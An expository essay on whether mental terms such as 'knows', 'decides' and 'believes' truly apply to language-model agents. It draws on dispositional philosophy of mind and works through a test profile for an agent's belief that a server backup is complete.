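# Whether systems described as able to act have the dispositions their mental terms imply

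## What is claimed when a system is called an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and does something that changes them. Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Since developers gave these models the ability to run code, browse the web and edit files, people have used the word "agent" mostly for systems built on them. People also describe these systems in mental terms, saying that an agent knows a customer's address, wants to finish a task, understood the instructions or decided to delete a folder.

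Mental terms such as "know" and "decide" ordinarily describe people and, more loosely, animals. Philosophers disagree about what these terms mean when applied to machines. On one long-standing account, a mental term describes how a thing tends to behave, draw conclusions and perhaps feel across a wide range of circumstances. If that account is right, other people can check a claim that a system knows or decides something.

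### Two senses of the word

The computing sense of "agent" requires little of a system and doesn't mention beliefs. A thermostat meets it, since it reads a temperature and switches a heater. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, gives a somewhat stricter definition, also without mentioning beliefs. It defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their policy, meaning the rule that maps situations to actions. A plain thermostat fails this definition because its rule never changes, but a heating controller that adjusts to how fast a particular house warms up would pass.

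The everyday sense of "agent" implies much more. A woman who moves a meeting wants something, has beliefs about her situation, and moves the meeting because of both. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) records a symposium at which philosophers and computer scientists compared how their fields talk about agency. One speaker, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, said that agency in philosophy involves interacting with an environment, adapting to it and pursuing one's own ends. In his view, current AI agents do the first two, but people assign their goals.

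Another speaker, Jeff Sebo, thought it was a mistake to look for a single property and proposed three levels of agency. Minimal agency is goal-directed, adaptive behaviour. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, the kind most closely associated with adult humans, adds the capacity to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. The computing definitions require minimal agency at most, whereas calling something an agent in everyday talk usually implies at least intentional agency.

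A reader can slide from the thin sense to the rich one within a single sentence. Suppose a company advertises its product by saying, "Our agent noticed that your flight clashed with your dentist's appointment and decided to move the appointment." In the thin sense, this means that a program retrieved two calendar entries with overlapping times and changed one of them, which may be entirely true. But the words "noticed" and "decided" will lead most readers to expect that the product would also catch the clash if the flight appeared in an email instead of the calendar, that it had some reason for moving the appointment and not the flight, and that it would be more reluctant to move a heart operation. The facts about the calendar entries support none of these expectations.

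Grammar makes it easier to move from describing what a system does to attributing mental states to it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where "says" puts ChatGPT in the grammatical position of a speaker who means something. They offer "agentic tool" as a middle term for a system that pursues specified goals with some operational autonomy, but whose objectives and limits come from human design and use. The term leaves open whether the system has intentions.

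### How a language model agent is built

Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that wraps around the model and controls how and when it runs. Dividing each of these two parts further helps in judging mental terms.

The **trained model** is a large set of numbers, determined by training, and the calculation that uses them. Given some text, the calculation assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

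A **running instance** is one such process working on one text. A company may run thousands of instances of the same model at once, each on a different text, and what happens in one normally doesn't change the others or the stored numbers.

The **instructions**, often called the system prompt, are text that the developer places before the user's request. For example, the developer might write that the system manages calendars and should ask before cancelling anything.

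The **tools** are other programs that the harness can run, such as a calendar search, a web browser or a command line.

The **loop** connects the tools to the model. In the calendar case, the harness first combines the instructions, the request and a description of each tool into one text. The model continues this text with a line that names the calendar search and a date in an agreed format. The harness detects this line, runs the search and appends the results to the text. The model then continues the longer text, perhaps with a request to change an entry, and the cycle repeats, without anyone needing to step in, until the output contains a final answer.

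The **memory**, if there is one, consists of stored notes that the harness can later put back into the text. The model's only record of earlier steps is the text the harness supplies, so without such notes a new conversation begins with no record of previous ones.

These divisions affect whether a sentence about an agent is true. "The agent remembers that you prefer morning flights" may be true of the whole assembly, which includes a file recording that preference, but false of the trained model, which would produce the same output for any customer without the file. "The agent wants to avoid clashes" may be based on a line that a developer typed into the instructions. Which of these things acts, if any, depends on what acting requires, and philosophers have proposed several conditions.

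### Dispositions, and a question that tests can answer

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile, which means roughly that it would break if someone knocked it onto a stone floor. It is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. People can check whether it is fragile without waiting for an accident, for instance by dropping other glasses from the same batch or examining how the material cracks.

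In defining a disposition, the conditions matter as much as the response. A brick breaks if someone hits it hard enough with a sledgehammer, but that does not make it fragile. A glass that survives a fall onto a mattress may still be fragile.

Mental terms, on the dispositional account, work like "fragile" but with many more tendencies bundled together. Someone who knows that the shop shuts at five will say "five" when a neighbour asks, will set off by half past four, will conclude that a six o'clock errand has to wait until tomorrow, and will be surprised to find the door open at seven. She has these tendencies even while asleep. The general question about an AI system then takes this form:

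*If a label implies dispositions D1 to Dn, does the system have them?*

Put this way, the question allows a partial answer. A calendar agent might give a shop's correct closing time whenever a user asks, yet book an errand there for after it closes. It would then have one disposition of someone who knows when the shop closes but lack another. Someone has to choose which dispositions to list, however, and a short or convenient list makes it easy for a system to qualify for the label. If the list includes feelings, such as surprise, it is unclear what test would settle whether a system has them. Some philosophers also hold that a system could have every behavioural disposition on the list without having the mental state.

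Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied this kind of reasoning to the word "learning", although she did not speak of dispositions. She wrote that if a machine has learned something in the human sense, we would expect it to be able to use what it has learned in different contexts. She found that machines often could not, and pointed out that a subfield, transfer learning, was devoted to the problem. Her finding concerns the systems of 2021 and is little evidence about later ones, but the expectation still holds and can be tested on current systems.

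### McDermott's complaint

Criticism of mental labels in AI dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". The paper attacks, among other habits, the use of names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL for parts of a program. In a passage quoted by Mitchell, McDermott writes that a programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent" and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggests calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether the programmer can convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

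McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that, as Ireson-Paine explains, describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. Ireson-Paine's short appreciation, which borrows the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, also notes that McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes.

The remedy worked on data as well as on routines. Some programs of the period stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, quotes McDermott's suggestion to rename the second label G1073 and see whether the system still looks impressive. Once the link joins HAPPINESS to G1073, it is plain that most of the apparent knowledge came from the reader's English.

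McDermott allowed that G0034 might implement part of understanding, but he asked the programmer to show that it does. This puts the burden of proof on whoever applies the label. Asking about D1 to Dn is a more detailed version of the same request.

Renaming is less useful for a language model than it was for the programs of 1976, whose parts people named by hand. The numbers inside a trained model have no names to remove. The suggestive words are now in the harness, where a text file is called "memory", in the titles of tests, and in the model's output. Among the tests, Mitchell points to the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Machines had already passed the measured human score on it, but she thought it tested only very limited versions of language understanding and let systems succeed through statistical shortcuts. When a model prints "I understand", no programmer chose the verb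 for that occasion. The phrase is common in the human writing on which the model was trained, so its appearance is weak evidence of anything, and a tester has to look at what else the system does.

Mitchell argues that this vocabulary can mislead the public and the press, and can shape how experts think about their systems without their noticing, even when the people using it know it is shorthand. Her example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose lead researcher said that it only "thought it would win" towards the end of one match. He presumably had no illusions about AlphaGo's inner life.

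### The charge that "act" and "decide" assume too much

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a conference paper reissued in January 2026, extends the complaint from nouns inside programs to the verbs people use about them. Rehak argues that people who say an AI system "acts" or "decides" assume that it is capable of agency and does more than behave as a complex tool for somebody else's purpose. On Rehak's demanding definition, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of having done otherwise, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. In Rehak's view, AI systems have none of these. People set their goals from outside, and any variation in their outputs from run to run comes from random parameters that developers built in. Rehak concludes that talk of independent agents draws attention away from the companies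 and authorities that build, buy and deploy the systems.

Two claims need separate treatment. The first is that the word "decides" implies a demanding list of conditions, and the second is that no current system meets any of them. Someone could accept the first and still want evidence for the second where it can be obtained, as it can for internal representation. Freire and colleagues, who are doubtful about machine intentions, cite an experiment in which a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation changed the model's behaviour. They add that results like this do not settle whether a system has knowledge or understanding in the human sense. Still, such results make it hard to rule out internal representation without examining the system. By contrast, there is no agreed test for a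 moment of conscious decision.

Rehak's concern about responsibility survives either way. A company can be answerable for what its product does whether or not the product decided anything.

### Two camps and three verdicts

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) names the two broad positions in this debate. **Inflationism** is the view that at least some attributions of mental states or capacities to language models are accurate or appropriate, and **deflationism** is the view that none are. At the symposium Facal records, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi took the deflationist position, saying that language models have no beliefs, desires, intentions or other such states and are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data.

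Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that the division is rough. Many writers take a side on only one capacity, such as whether models grasp the meaning of words, and someone might well be an inflationist about belief and a deflationist about consciousness. Other authors use "inflationary" more narrowly, for people who are too quick to credit models with higher-order thought. In the broad sense, the term carries no such criticism, and it applies even to someone who thinks a model has only one mental state, such as a belief about train times.

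For any particular label there are three possible verdicts.

- It is **literally true** if the system has the dispositions that the word implies when people use it of each other.
- It is **true in an extended sense** if the word has a narrower meaning here, the speaker can say what that meaning is, and the system fits it. Researchers speak of "training" a model, for example, without implying that it learns in the way people do.
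- It is **false** if the system lacks the dispositions that the word implies on the reading the speaker intends.

Whether a sentence is true can depend on how it is read. "AlphaGo thought it would win" is true in an extended sense if it means that the program's computed estimate of its chance of winning had risen above 50 percent, but very probably false if it describes a player who knew what a game was and cared about the result.

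Grzankowski and colleagues favour reading mental terms literally unless somebody supplies a more plausible alternative. To their knowledge, nobody has systematically studied what scientists mean when they use these terms of language models. Their rule is useful because it requires anyone who defends the terms as shorthand to say what they are shorthand for.

The fact that a mental description of a system is useful does not by itself show that it is true. Freire and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to say that it "wants" to protect its queen. Philosophers dispute whether even excellent predictions are ever enough to make such a statement true.

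Reaching a verdict on a label takes several steps, and their order matters:

1. Write out the dispositions that the label implies. This comes before any look at the results, so that nobody can trim the list to fit them.
2. Settle what acting requires, and whether the label is meant for the trained model, a running instance or the whole assembly.
3. Ask whether being a program rules the label out whatever the system does. If it does, testing is pointless.
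4. Decide what counts as evidence, and in particular whether the right behaviour is enough or the inner workings matter too.
5. Test the system, first for what it believes and understands, and then for whether it acts on what it knows.
6. Give the verdict one disposition at a time, and state which reading of the label it applies to.

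## Writing out the dispositions a mental term implies

Philosophers tried to write out what mental terms imply long before anyone applied the terms to software. In 1935 Carl Hempel, a German philosopher of science, proposed translating sentences about minds into sentences about bodies and behaviour, with no loss of meaning. For example, he treated "he has a toothache" as an abbreviation for a list of findings that would confirm it. The man weeps, makes certain gestures, and says he has a toothache when asked what the matter is. He has a decayed tooth with exposed pulp, and his blood pressure, reaction speed and nervous system processes change in certain ways.

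Hempel was one of the logical empiricists, who held that the meaning of a statement lies in the observations that would verify it. His approach to mental terms is called logical behaviourism, although it also counts evidence such as a decayed tooth, which is not behaviour in the ordinary sense. He later came to think the position too restrictive. One difficulty is applying it to belief. An observer can usually see some sign of a toothache while it lasts, but a woman may believe for forty years that her grandfather was born in Cork and show no sign of it for years at a time.

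### Ryle's tendencies

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated many mental terms as names for tendencies. He was attacking the picture of the mind as a hidden thing inside the body, which he mocked as the ghost in the machine. He argued that someone who calls glass brittle entitles her hearers to infer that it will shatter if a stone hits it, and does not report an event inside the glass. Ryle thought that someone who calls her neighbour proud, or says what he believes, similarly entitles her hearers to draw inferences about him.

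The mental dispositions that interested Ryle show themselves in indefinitely many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself in more or less one. He remarked that Jane Austen had to present the actions, words, thoughts and feelings of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in a thousand situations to convey her particular pride. A mental term's dispositional profile is the whole set of dispositions it implies, and for most mental terms nobody could finish writing it down.

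Ryle illustrated belief with a skater who thinks the ice is dangerously thin, in a passage that Schwitzgebel (2002) quotes in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. The skater tells herself and others that the ice is thin, objects when someone denies it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, pictures accidents and warns other people. The list includes speech, inference, action, imagination and feeling, so a system could match part of it and miss the rest. For example, software that steers a delivery robot might print a warning about thin ice and still send the robot across the pond.

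People usually classify Ryle as a behaviourist, and he often played down inner experience. Schwitzgebel reads the skating passage as a sign that Ryle was less consistent than his reputation suggests, though he admits this reading is a little optimistic.

### When the "if" sentence and the disposition come apart

Each entry in a profile is a disposition, and the obvious way to define a disposition is with an "if". Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis:

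*x is disposed to do M in C if and only if x would do M if C held.*

M is the manifestation, or typical response, and C is the condition that sets it off. Salt is soluble in water because it would dissolve (M) if someone put it in water (C). Schwitzgebel uses the analysis as a rule of thumb and leaves the exact connection open. That is enough for salt, but the known counterexamples matter more for software, because the harness around a language model can easily reproduce them.

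C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live at that instant. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is then true, yet the wire is dead. If the device works in reverse, a live wire goes dead on contact, so the conditional is false although the wire is live. A **fink** is anything that adds or removes a disposition just when the condition for showing it arises.

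Harness code can behave like the electro-fink. Suppose a developer writes code that looks up the state of a backup whenever a user's question contains the word "backup", and adds the result to the model's input. If a tester asked about the backup, the agent would answer correctly, but her question would have produced the tendency she wanted to detect. Until someone asks, the model has no information about the backup, and the agent may overwrite the only good copy.

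Other counterexamples don't change the disposition. In 1992, Mark Johnston described a fragile glass cup with packing inside that protects it against knocks. The cup wouldn't break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile, because the packing is a **mask** that only stops the disposition from showing. Alexander Bird gave a similar case in 1998, in which a poison remains poisonous even when the person who swallows it takes an antidote in time. Johnston also described a gold chalice that an angel has decided to shatter if anyone drops it. Gold isn't fragile, so the angel is a **mimic**, producing the typical response of a fragile object in one that lacks the disposition.

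Both have counterparts in an agent. If the harness denies the agent permission to delete anything, the agent's tendency to delete redundant files won't show. If the harness adds "Backup complete" to the end of every report, users see the words a well-informed agent would produce, regardless of what the model itself would have written.

David Lewis repaired the analysis in 1997 by including the property that underlies the disposition. Leaving out some refinements, he held that x is disposed to do M in C if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C held and x kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause x to do M. This handles finks because the dead wire has no suitable property to keep, while the live wire has one, and current would flow if the wire kept it. For mimics, Lewis suggested specifying the response more narrowly, so that shattering by an angel's intervention isn't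 the relevant kind of breaking. Masks are harder to handle because the cup keeps its molecular structure throughout the fall and still doesn't break. Bird's antidotes were meant as counterexamples of this kind.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman took another route in 2008:

*x is disposed to do M in C if and only if x would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.*

A C-case is one fully specific way for the condition to hold. For a falling glass, the cases vary in height, angle, surface and whether there is packing. A fragile glass breaks in a large share of these cases, even if it survives the few with packing. Manley and Wasserman also imagined a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one particular corner, at one angle and with exactly the right force. If someone were about to drop it that way, it would count as fragile under the simple conditional, but not under the proportional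 version, because it survives nearly every fall. The proportional version also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, since it can break in a larger share of cases.

Measuring a disposition by the proportion of cases in which it shows suits language models, because the same question can get different answers from one run to the next. A tester can ask a question a hundred times, in different wordings and at different points in a task. If the agent answers correctly 96 times, the other four don't refute the disposition, just as a glass is still fragile if it survives a fall in a padded box. One strange wording that changes the answer doesn't refute it either, just as a concrete block can be sturdy even if it would break when dropped on one particular corner.

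The proportional version doesn't specify which cases to count or how large a share is suitable. Testing an agent on a hundred rewordings of one question produces a percentage but shows little about how the agent would behave in a hundred different tasks. Lewis's version has a different practical difficulty, because establishing property B requires looking inside the system.

### No behaviour without a desire

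Belief poses a problem even when single dispositions are written out correctly. In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach pointed out that no particular behaviour follows from a belief alone. His example was Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century writer, who did penance by standing bareheaded in the market place at Uttoxeter. Johnson may have first waited there for a shower to start. An onlooker who didn't know about the penance could not have told from this behaviour that he expected rain.

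Roderick Chisholm raised a similar objection in the same year. In Schwitzgebel's retelling, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and has a roughly correct idea of the way. Anyone who defines his belief by his behaviour therefore has to mention a desire and other beliefs. Defining those by behaviour means mentioning still more desires or beliefs, so Hempel's programme can't translate mental terms away.

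Robert Stalnaker's answer, in *Inquiry* (1984), was to define belief and desire as a pair. In outline:

- Someone desires that P if she tends to act in ways that would bring P about, supposing her beliefs were true.
- Someone believes that P if she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires, supposing that P and her other beliefs were true.

The pair handles Johnson's case well. He wants to get wet, and standing bareheaded in the square would achieve that if rain were on the way. A shopper who opens her umbrella wants to stay dry, and opening it would keep her dry if rain were on the way. Both believe that rain is on the way, although they do opposite things, and nobody has to list every desire that might combine with that belief.

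Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire each depend on the other, so the same behaviour can fit different pairs of beliefs and desires equally well. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day and want to stay dry, or he may expect rain and want to get wet. Stalnaker recognised that the definitions leave too much open, so he added a requirement that beliefs depend, in normal conditions, on the facts they are about.

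The same ambiguity arises when an agent deletes the original files after a backup. The agent may believe that the copy is complete and have the goal of keeping the data safe, or it may have no such belief and nothing in its workings that favours keeping the data. The deletion looks the same in both cases, so a tester who wants to learn about the belief has to establish the goal another way.

### Pain that nobody shows

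Hilary Putnam raised a different objection in "Brains and Behavior", a paper from the early 1960s. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but have trained themselves to suppress every wince and cry. They may admit to being in pain, but they do so in a pleasant, level voice. If being in pain consisted of behaving as people in pain do, the super-spartans would hardly be in pain.

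A defender of dispositions can answer that the tendency to cry out is still there and that training masks it, as packing masks the fragility of a cup. Putnam anticipated this reply and imagined people who no longer even talk about pain, and whose descendants are born that way. These descendants have no disposition to show pain that training could mask, but Putnam thought it still made sense to suppose that they feel it.

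Schwitzgebel replies that other kinds of disposition also count. Super-spartans still tend to have certain experiences and draw certain conclusions, and he argues that if they didn't, there would be no reason to credit them with the mental state. He says the same of Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them.

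The reply works only for someone who doesn't share Hempel's aim, because a tendency to feel something is not behaviour and other people can't observe it directly. Schwitzgebel accepts this, since he never set out to reduce talk of minds to talk of anything else. This also lets him grant Chisholm's point and mention other beliefs and desires when he writes out the profile of one belief.

### Behaviour, thought and feeling

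Philosophers use the word "belief" broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it covers roughly whatever we take to be true, including mundane facts, such as that there is a coffee mug on the desk, and it requires no active reflection. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge has dispositions of three kinds.

- **Behavioural dispositions** show in what she says and does. She will say that there is beer if the subject comes up, go to the fridge if she wants one and offer a beer to a thirsty guest.
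- **Cognitive dispositions** lead to other mental states. She will conclude that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house.
- **Phenomenal dispositions** lead to conscious experiences. She will sometimes say to herself that there's beer in the fridge, and she will feel surprise if she opens the door and finds none.

Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. To have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough, and in the respects that matter on the occasion. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of inner agreement is not enough, because people can feel that they agree with a sentence they don't understand. He compares beliefs to character traits. A hot-tempered man is quick to anger and slow to cool off, and no further fact about him makes him hot-tempered.

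Schwitzgebel's later paper *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) extends his approach from belief to desiring, intending, fearing, trusting and other attitudes. On this account, to have an attitude is mainly to interact with the world in patterns that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of that attitude. "Wants to finish the task" therefore has a dispositional profile, just as "knows the address" does.

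#### Excuses

These dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may be too stingy to offer his beer to anyone, or an armed man may have ordered him to keep quiet about it. Schwitzgebel treats such lapses as **excused**, meaning that they don't count against saying that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge. If Joe understands the question, has no wish to lie and is under no pressure, but still denies having any beer, his denial does count against saying that he believes it.

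Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates the two kinds of lapse in every case, but he offers two considerations. The first is how widely the pattern is likely to break down, given this lapse. Joe's silence with a gun at his head is no evidence of what he will do when the gunman leaves, but a sincere denial suggests that he will also buy beer he doesn't need and fail to look in the fridge when he is thirsty. The second is how much the affected situations matter to the person making the judgement.

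Testers also need to distinguish a masked disposition from a missing one, because either can produce a poor result. Failure with only one tool or phrasing suggests that the disposition is masked, while failure across unrelated tasks suggests that it is missing. A single failure rarely shows which is the case, so testers have to look for a pattern over many trials.

#### In-between cases

Some people have only some of the dispositions that a belief implies. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when she speaks, she correctly uses words like *anarquista* as masculine when the meaning requires it. She will defend the rule in a debate about Spanish grammar, so in that context it is fair to say she believes it. But a friend who wonders whether she will embarrass herself in Madrid has reason to say she doesn't.

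Ellen is confident of the rule in some situations and acts confidently against it in others, so a degree of confidence, such as 60 percent, doesn't capture her attitude. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have fully described her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

Mixed cases often follow familiar patterns. A driver knows how far to turn the wheel to get into her own driveway but couldn't put it into words. A man can't recall an old acquaintance's surname but picks it out at once from a list. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely assert that the races are intellectually equal but often react as if they weren't. He thinks that such a person judges the races equal when she says so, but that in the dispositional sense she is in between believing it and not believing it. An agent that states a rule correctly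 and then breaks it could be described the same way, if it has anything like beliefs.

### Belief with an asterisk

The phenomenal dispositions make this account hard to apply to machines, since there is no agreed way to find out whether a machine feels surprise. Schwitzgebel thinks that an entity without any conscious experience could be at best a borderline believer, though other philosophers disagree. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he sets the matter aside by defining a narrower term, **belief***, which requires a believer's behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that one can describe through networks of behavioural ones. It implies nothing about consciousness.

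For a language model and a proposition P, he lists five conditions:

1. Asked directly about P, the model consistently outputs P or something to the same effect.
2. It frequently does so when P bears on something else that it is writing, for example when the question is about Q and P supports Q.
3. It rarely outputs the denial of P, a denial of something that plainly follows from P, or words that a reader would take as a confession of ignorance.
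4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to output, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later.
5. All this stays fairly stable unless evidence against P turns up.

Words like "frequently" and "rarely" indicate roughly how often the behavior must occur, as "a suitable proportion" does in Manley and Wasserman's account. Schwitzgebel regards this vagueness as an advantage because it lets people apply the term as strictly as their purposes require. He also says that others could refine the conditions and add to them.

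He gives an example of a model falling short. On 11 March 2025, he asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The reply first named iron. It then gave manganese's atomic number as 25, calculated that the element two places along was number 27, and called that iron too. Next it correctly listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and it ended by naming cobalt without noting the change. On other tries, the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

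This behaviour fails the first and third conditions on the list. Yet the model output the right atomic numbers and the right order, and the final answer follows from them. The natural description is that it had several of the dispositions of something that knows this part of the periodic table, but lacked a reliable tendency to combine them. Saying only that it knows or doesn't know would leave this out.

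Schwitzgebel concluded at the time that language models generally did not meet the conditions, because they invented facts, changed their answers and were easily talked out of what they had just asserted. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, where he found their answers very stable and well connected to their implications. Anthropic has replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times since then, so the manganese reply illustrates how to apply the conditions but is weak evidence about current models.

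All five conditions concern text, which is too narrow for an agent that can act. Schwitzgebel partly addresses this with the example of a robot that assists a nurse. If the robot knows* where the pills are, it goes straight to the right drawer, while a robot that doesn't has to search. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, a robot with the old belief* will go to the old drawer. A sophisticated one will then ask whether somebody moved them, look elsewhere or call for help. At the least, it won't hold out an empty hand to the patient when the pills are due.

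### Moore and Botterill's criticism

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that adding feelings and excuses does not save the dispositional account of belief. Their main objection, developed from one that Geach and Chisholm raised, is that what a believer does depends on how the belief interacts with all her other mental states. Most people who think a cup contains hemlock won't drink from it, but Socrates was sure that his did and drank. Schwitzgebel can treat Socrates as an exception to a general pattern, but Moore and Botterill deny that most beliefs have such a pattern.

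They sort beliefs by how regularly the beliefs connect with desires. The belief that it is raining combines with the common wish to keep dry, so it has something like a typical effect. They complain that defenders of dispositions always pick examples of this sort. By contrast, the belief that it is 6.30 a.m. sends one person back under the duvet and makes another leap out of bed to catch a train, and its effects differ again at an airport or on a battlefield. Any list of its dispositions, sorted by desire and situation, becomes "horridly disjunctive".

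The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any connection with what most people want, so the only disposition left is a tendency to say so when asked, and even that depends on a wish to be informative. Moore and Botterill compare the dispositional account to defining the distance between two towns by the time it takes to travel between them, with limping treated as a special exception. They hold that beliefs are stored information and that dispositions are among the effects of beliefs.

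Relativising dispositions to desires, as Stalnaker's pair of definitions does, doesn't satisfy them either. They note that this is hard to reconcile with also treating desires as dispositions. But the complaint about endless lists is weaker against Stalnaker, because his definition covers all desires without listing any.

Schwitzgebel also has a partial answer. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous will normally refuse to wear them, but might put them on to repel an unwanted suitor. He counts this unusual tendency as part of what it is to find them hideous. By the same reasoning, the profile would include Socrates' drinking and the traveller's leap out of bed. But much of the complaint still stands, because a profile that covers every possible combination of aims can't be short, and only someone who already understands the belief could extend it to new cases.

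Moore and Botterill also reject the claim that in-between cases support a dispositional account of belief. They borrow Schwitzgebel's example of Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed, tells his wife and plans a detour, but drives towards the bridge as usual the next morning. They suggest that Ben stored the news but failed to access it while half asleep, so habit took over. Someone who can't recall an old friend's name until he sees it in a list has also stored a name he can't easily access. A man who believes in God in church and argues against religion in the seminar room may hold two contradictory beliefs. Describing all three cases as "in between" overlooks their different causes.

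This last point is useful to anyone who tests software. Two agents may match half of a profile, one because a note never reached the model's text and the other because the text contains two conflicting notes, and they need different repairs. The argument about what a belief is matters less at this stage. Moore and Botterill agree that dispositions provide evidence of beliefs, so someone who shares their view can still write out a profile and test against it. But their 6.30 example means that the profile has to specify the situation and the goals, or it will predict nothing.

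### A profile for "the agent believes the backup is complete"

Suppose an agent looks after a company's server. Overnight, another program copies the customer database to a second machine. In the morning, the harness adds to the agent's text a log line stating that the copy finished without errors. A technician says that the agent believes the backup is complete. The table lists six of the conditionals this implies.

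| | If... | then the agent... | Goal that this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a user asks whether the backup is complete, in whatever words | answers that it is | Answering truthfully |
| 2 | the next task is to delete the original files as soon as a full copy exists | deletes them without making another copy | Freeing space while keeping the data |
| 3 | the first machine breaks down and a user needs the database | restores it from the copy | Getting the data back |
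| 4 | a user asks whether yesterday's orders, which are in the database, would survive a disk failure | concludes that they would, and answers accordingly | None for the conclusion; truthfulness for the answer |
| 5 | a listing shows that half the tables are missing from the copy | stops treating the backup as complete, and checks or reports the problem | None for the change of view; keeping the data safe for the check or report |
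| 6 | it works on something else for an hour and no new evidence arrives | still responds as in rows 1 to 4 | The same goals as in those rows |

The profile leaves out any feeling of surprise at the missing tables. An agent that satisfies all six rows can therefore reasonably be said to have belief*, and the technician's sentence is true in that extended sense. Whether it is also literally true depends on whether belief requires experience.

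The third column shows where Geach's objection applies. An agent that believes the backup is complete and aims to keep the data would fit row 2, but so would an agent that deletes whatever a task mentions. A tester can tell them apart by keeping the instructions the same and changing the log in half the runs to show that the copy stopped at 40 percent. If the agent deletes the originals in those runs too, the deletions are not evidence of a belief about the backup.

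She can also leave the log unchanged and change the goal. An agent that has the belief and is told to keep two copies at all times should leave the originals alone and still answer "yes" in row 1. This doesn't prove that the agent has the goal in any rich sense, since an instruction in the text is only a first indication of what a system pursues.

Finks, masks and mimics can make the results for individual rows misleading. A harness that looks up the backup's state whenever someone mentions it is a fink, because the agent passes row 1 despite having no information until the question arrived. The tester should therefore also include tasks that never mention the backup. A lack of permission to delete is a mask, which makes the agent fail row 2 while the other rows hold. A scheduled script that removes the originals at nine o'clock is a mimic, because row 2 would look satisfied even if the agent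 did nothing.

How many rows an agent must satisfy depends on how someone will use the description, as with Ellen's Spanish. A manager who wants a status line for a morning report may need only row 1. An engineer about to let the agent delete the originals has more reason to care about rows 2 and 5. If the agent still answers "yes" after a listing has shown that half the tables are missing, it may only be repeating the log, and the engineer would be unwise to rely on it.

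## What acting requires, and which part of the system would be the actor

The backup profile uses many verbs of action, such as deleting, restoring and reporting. But computers do many things that nobody would call actions, such as giving off heat. When a language model agent deletes a folder, a disk changes because a program ran a line of text as a command. Whether the agent acted depends on what separates an action from a mere output, and on which thing the word "agent" refers to.

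### One event under several descriptions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an event is an intentional action only under some description. She imagined a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house, after someone has poisoned the source. The same movement can be described as moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank or poisoning the people in the house. If he doesn't know about the poison, he fills the tank intentionally but doesn't poison anyone intentionally.

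Her test was whether the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason. The man can say why he is pumping. If asked why he is making the pump click in a rhythm, he may reply that he hadn't noticed, in which case he has no reason to give.

A tool call can also be described in several ways. The model outputs a delete command, the harness runs it, a folder disappears, the disk gains free space, and a company loses its only copy of some invoices. Anscombe's question is less useful here, because a language model will output a reason for almost anything. A tester learns more by varying the facts and observing what the agent does. If the agent leaves the folder alone when the disk has plenty of room, but otherwise deletes it whether or not a listing shows invoices inside, then the need for space guided the deletion and the presence of invoices did not.

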